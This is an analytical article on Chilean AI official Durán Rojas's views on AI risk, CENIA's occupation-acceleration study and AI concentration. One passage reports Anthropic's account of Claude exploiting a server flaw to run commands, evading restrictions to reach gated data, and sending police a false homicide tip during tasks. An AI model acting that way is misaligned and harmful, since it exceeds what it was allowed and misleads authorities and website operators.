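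## His public statements on AI risk, jobs and concentrated power

In September 2026, Durán told La Tercera that AI poses a real danger "en malas manos" (in the wrong hands). According to Ferraro, he thinks the threat comes from people who use AI irresponsibly, not from AI itself. Days earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, had called for slower AI development. It is unclear whether Durán was responding to that call. The article's headline and summary mention a debate about AI's possible dangers, but not Amodei or a slowdown.

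Durán Rojas's closest statement on the pace of AI development is an older one, in slides from December 2025. He wrote that the race for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) "nos está favoreciendo", or is working in our favor. He noted on the same slide that the cost of running models had fallen dramatically in 12 months. This is a customer's view, since Chile benefits from cheaper models without competing in the race. The statement doesn't address whether the race is safe, and he may have changed his mind by September.

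### Misuse and harm from the system itself

Durán's claim relies on a distinction between misuse risk, such as a criminal using a model to write malware, and harm that arises from a system's own behavior, such as a model breaking into a server to finish a harmless task. AI companies make a similar distinction. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, for example, covers threats "caused largely by model actions" and excludes those in which people who intend harm play a central role.

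There are good reasons to put misuse first. Some people already want to commit fraud or build weapons, and a more capable tool helps them whether or not it behaves unexpectedly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it also introduced safeguards against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the announcement that the blog thezvi quotes in *Claude 4 You*. Chile can also do more about misuse. It trains none of the leading models and has little influence on how they behave, but its courts, police and schools can affect how people use them.

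Anthropic's safeguards included measures to prevent theft of the model's weights. LatamGPT's weights are public, so CENIA can't take them back from someone who misuses the model. The current version is probably too weak to add much danger, but that may not be true of a much stronger successor.

AI can also be dangerous when nobody is misusing it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published three weeks after Durán's interview, describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have on real websites, some run by US government agencies. It exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and it got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. In July, a small version of Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks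 on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world impact. It considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported on 30 July and 9 September, before Durán spoke. Even so, the false tip is a counterexample to the view that AI does harm only when someone misuses it.

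Durán could reply that Anthropic was irresponsible to let a model act on real websites, and "irresponsible use" is broad enough to include that. But people build and run every AI system, so this reading makes any accident count as misuse, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide where to look for danger. Accidents and deliberate misuse also need different remedies. Stricter limits on what the model could do might have prevented the false tip, but keeping AI away from criminals would not have.

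Two months earlier, in his July column for TVN, Durán had described a danger that doesn't require anyone to do wrong. He argued that developers increasingly train the leading models on text that other models have generated. If the models lack Chilean data to begin with, he wrote, the text they generate is unlikely to portray Chile accurately, and in the long run the country's identity would disappear. That forecast is speculative, but it shows that he sees a wider range of dangers in AI than the La Tercera headline suggests.

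The column discussed a government proposal in a national reconstruction bill. The proposal would create a broad exception letting developers mine any text they can legally access. Durán called the concerns of the press and the creative industries legitimate, then compared them to the logician Kurt Gödel, who starved because he feared being poisoned. CENIA trains models on this kind of text, so it would benefit from the exception.

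### Can AI speed up a whole job?

On 27 August 2026, Durán appeared on TVN to discuss Bill Gates's warnings about job losses and cyberattacks. The headline of *No hay ningún tipo de trabajo u ocupación en Chile que sea* (24 Horas, 2026) quotes him as saying that no occupation in Chile is "100% acelerable" (able to be fully accelerated) with generative AI.

In his December 2025 slides, Durán Rojas defines acceleration as achieving the same or a better result in half the time or less. On the next slide he adds "augmentation" and "automation / replacement" without defining them. Augmentation usually means that a tool helps a worker do more or better work, and replacement usually means that a machine does the work instead. Acceleration is compatible with both. If an accountant can close the books in half the time, the firm may take on more clients or employ fewer accountants.

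The claim almost certainly comes from CENIA's *Inteligencia Artificial Generativa, oportunidades para el futuro del trabajo* (2024), a study of Chile's 100 most common occupations, which employ about 6 million people, or 62% of the workforce. CENIA's partners included the labor ministry, the state training service, academics from Stanford and an arm of SOFOFA, the national industry federation. The study lists Durán as one of six collaborators and as CENIA's manager, so he was promoted no later than December 2024.

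The researchers used a database of about 200,000 tasks from the American company Workhelix, which matched each Chilean occupation to the most similar one in its records. They dropped street vendors, for whom they found no good match. For each task in the remaining 99 occupations, Workhelix asked whether generative AI could halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It combined human judgment with language models and other software to give each task a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (fully open to acceleration). Tasks that need extra software, staff training or reorganized work fall in between. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by time:

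occupation score = sum of (share of working time × task score)

The study's example is a salesperson who spends 17 of 40 weekly hours on proposals, sales material and expense reports. These desk tasks therefore have a combined weight of 0.425, and everything else has a weight of 0.575. With made-up scores of 0.9 for the desk tasks and 0.1 for the rest, the job would score 0.425 × 0.9 + 0.575 × 0.1 = 0.44.

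The 99 occupations averaged 0.48, or 0.45 when weighted by the number of workers. About 1.2 million people work in occupations that score above 0.6. On average, they earn more than twice as much as people in the lowest-scoring jobs, which are mostly manual.

CENIA also multiplied the scores by wages and got a sum equal to almost 12% of Chile's GDP. This sum is closer to the value of the working time that AI could affect than to an economic gain. Halving that time would free up time worth about 6% of GDP, and CENIA says the effect on the economy depends on how people use the time they save.

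Durán's claim is true of these scores, but the method almost guarantees it. An occupation can reach 1 only if all its tasks score 1, and CENIA notes that even tasks that AI clearly speeds up usually score lower. Durán also said "any" occupation in Chile, but the study leaves out 38% of the workforce and takes its task data mainly from the United States. CENIA called the results a snapshot that would need updating after a major advance. Durán made the claim on TVN 20 months later, after AI had improved a great deal.

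### What the claim leaves open

Even if no job can be fully accelerated, fewer people may be needed to do the same work. Suppose that AI exactly halves the time spent on the share of work that the score represents. The work of ten people then needs 10 × (1 − score / 2) people:

| Occupation | Score | People needed for the work of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 0.87 | 5.7 |
| Secondary school teachers | 0.75 | 6.3 |
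| Accountants | 0.72 | 6.4 |
| Average of the 99 occupations | 0.48 | 7.6 |
| Earth-moving machine operators | 0.16 | 9.2 |

By this arithmetic, about 60,000 accountants could do the work that 93,617 do now, but this is not a forecast. CENIA warns against reading the scores as expected time savings, and many of the tasks need investment before AI is useful. Demand may also grow. The study cites a 2021 estimate that Chile would be short of 26,000 qualified teachers by 2025. Schools with too few teachers could use the saved time to cover classes without dismissing anyone. CENIA's list of questions left open by the study includes where acceleration means replacing workers and where it means augmenting them.

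Durán had sounded less reassuring in November 2024. In *Impacto de la inteligencia artificial en el mercado laboral, ocupaciones y tareas* (Durán, 2024), he cited an estimate that 27% of Chilean jobs were at high risk of automation, and asked what retraining was possible for administrative staff. He also warned in the slides that new workers develop fewer skills when they have less contact with experts. That problem could arise without any dismissals, and an acceleration score would not detect it.

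Cea, Lueje-Seeger and Wachter (2024), in *Automatización y el futuro del empleo en Chile*, criticize Chile's national AI policy for emphasizing new jobs and productivity while dismissing the possibility of a serious rise in unemployment. The same objection applies to Durán's TVN quote if viewers take it as reassurance about unemployment, which the study can't provide.

### Advice to companies

Much of the acceleration depends on what employers do. CENIA's study follows the method of Eloundou and colleagues, who found that language models could greatly speed up about 15% of tasks in the United States on their own, and between 47% and 56% with additional software built around them.

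Durán has given little recorded advice to companies. The headline of Radio Infinita's June 2026 interview quotes him as saying that CENIA opens paths for companies to take advantage of AI, which describes the center's role but gives companies no advice. The accompanying text is about Hazlo con IA ("Do it with AI"), a free training program that enrolled 150,000 people in less than a year. At the stated US$12 per person, the total is about US$1.8 million. The station calls it the largest free AI course in Latin America with properly measured learning, but the text includes no learning results.

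In October, Durán and Julián Herman of the consultancy BCG discussed why Chilean companies lag in adopting AI despite the country's good connectivity, data and talent. *Fuerza laboral y rediseño de procesos* (Olmos, 2026) highlights two gaps, the workforce and process redesign, but it is unclear which man stressed which. CENIA's head of studies, Sebastián Adasme, made a similar argument the next month in Cooperativa's *CENIA* (2026). He said workers already use tools such as ChatGPT for their own tasks, but productivity will not visibly improve until companies build AI into their workflows and organization.

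The 2024 study contains the most concrete advice with Durán's name on it. CENIA recommends starting with "ganancias rápidas" (quick wins), jobs where speeding up the work is very valuable and AI is easy to introduce. Early successes would give a company the experience and credibility to try harder cases. This is sensible for a first project, but it favors tasks that need little reorganization, and Adasme argues that reorganization is what companies lack.

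Training managers may help companies adopt AI tools. According to the slides *Hazlo con IA* (2025), companies whose leaders took a course on AI strategy adopted an average of 1.37 more tools than a control group. The control group makes this better evidence than enrollment figures, but a company can adopt more tools without becoming more productive.

### Concentration in the United States and China

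In the August interview, Durán also warned that AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. 24 Horas does not report his reasons, but the warning fits his argument for a regional model.

In his July column, Durán cites a figure of more than US$320 billion for global investment in computing infrastructure in 2025, more than Chile's GDP. He wants to attract some of that money by offering data center companies legal certainty about training data, along with Chile's renewable energy and connectivity. Chile would gain investment and possibly easier access to computing. But the large cloud companies he hopes to attract are mostly American, so their data centers would do little to reduce the concentration he warns about.

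Concentrated power is also hard to fit into his view that the danger is AI in the wrong hands. A company can raise the price of a model that a country's schools and hospitals depend on, or withdraw it, without misusing AI in any ordinary sense. Concentration could make a slowdown like the one Amodei proposed easier to arrange, because fewer developers would have to agree, but Chile would have little say in the terms.
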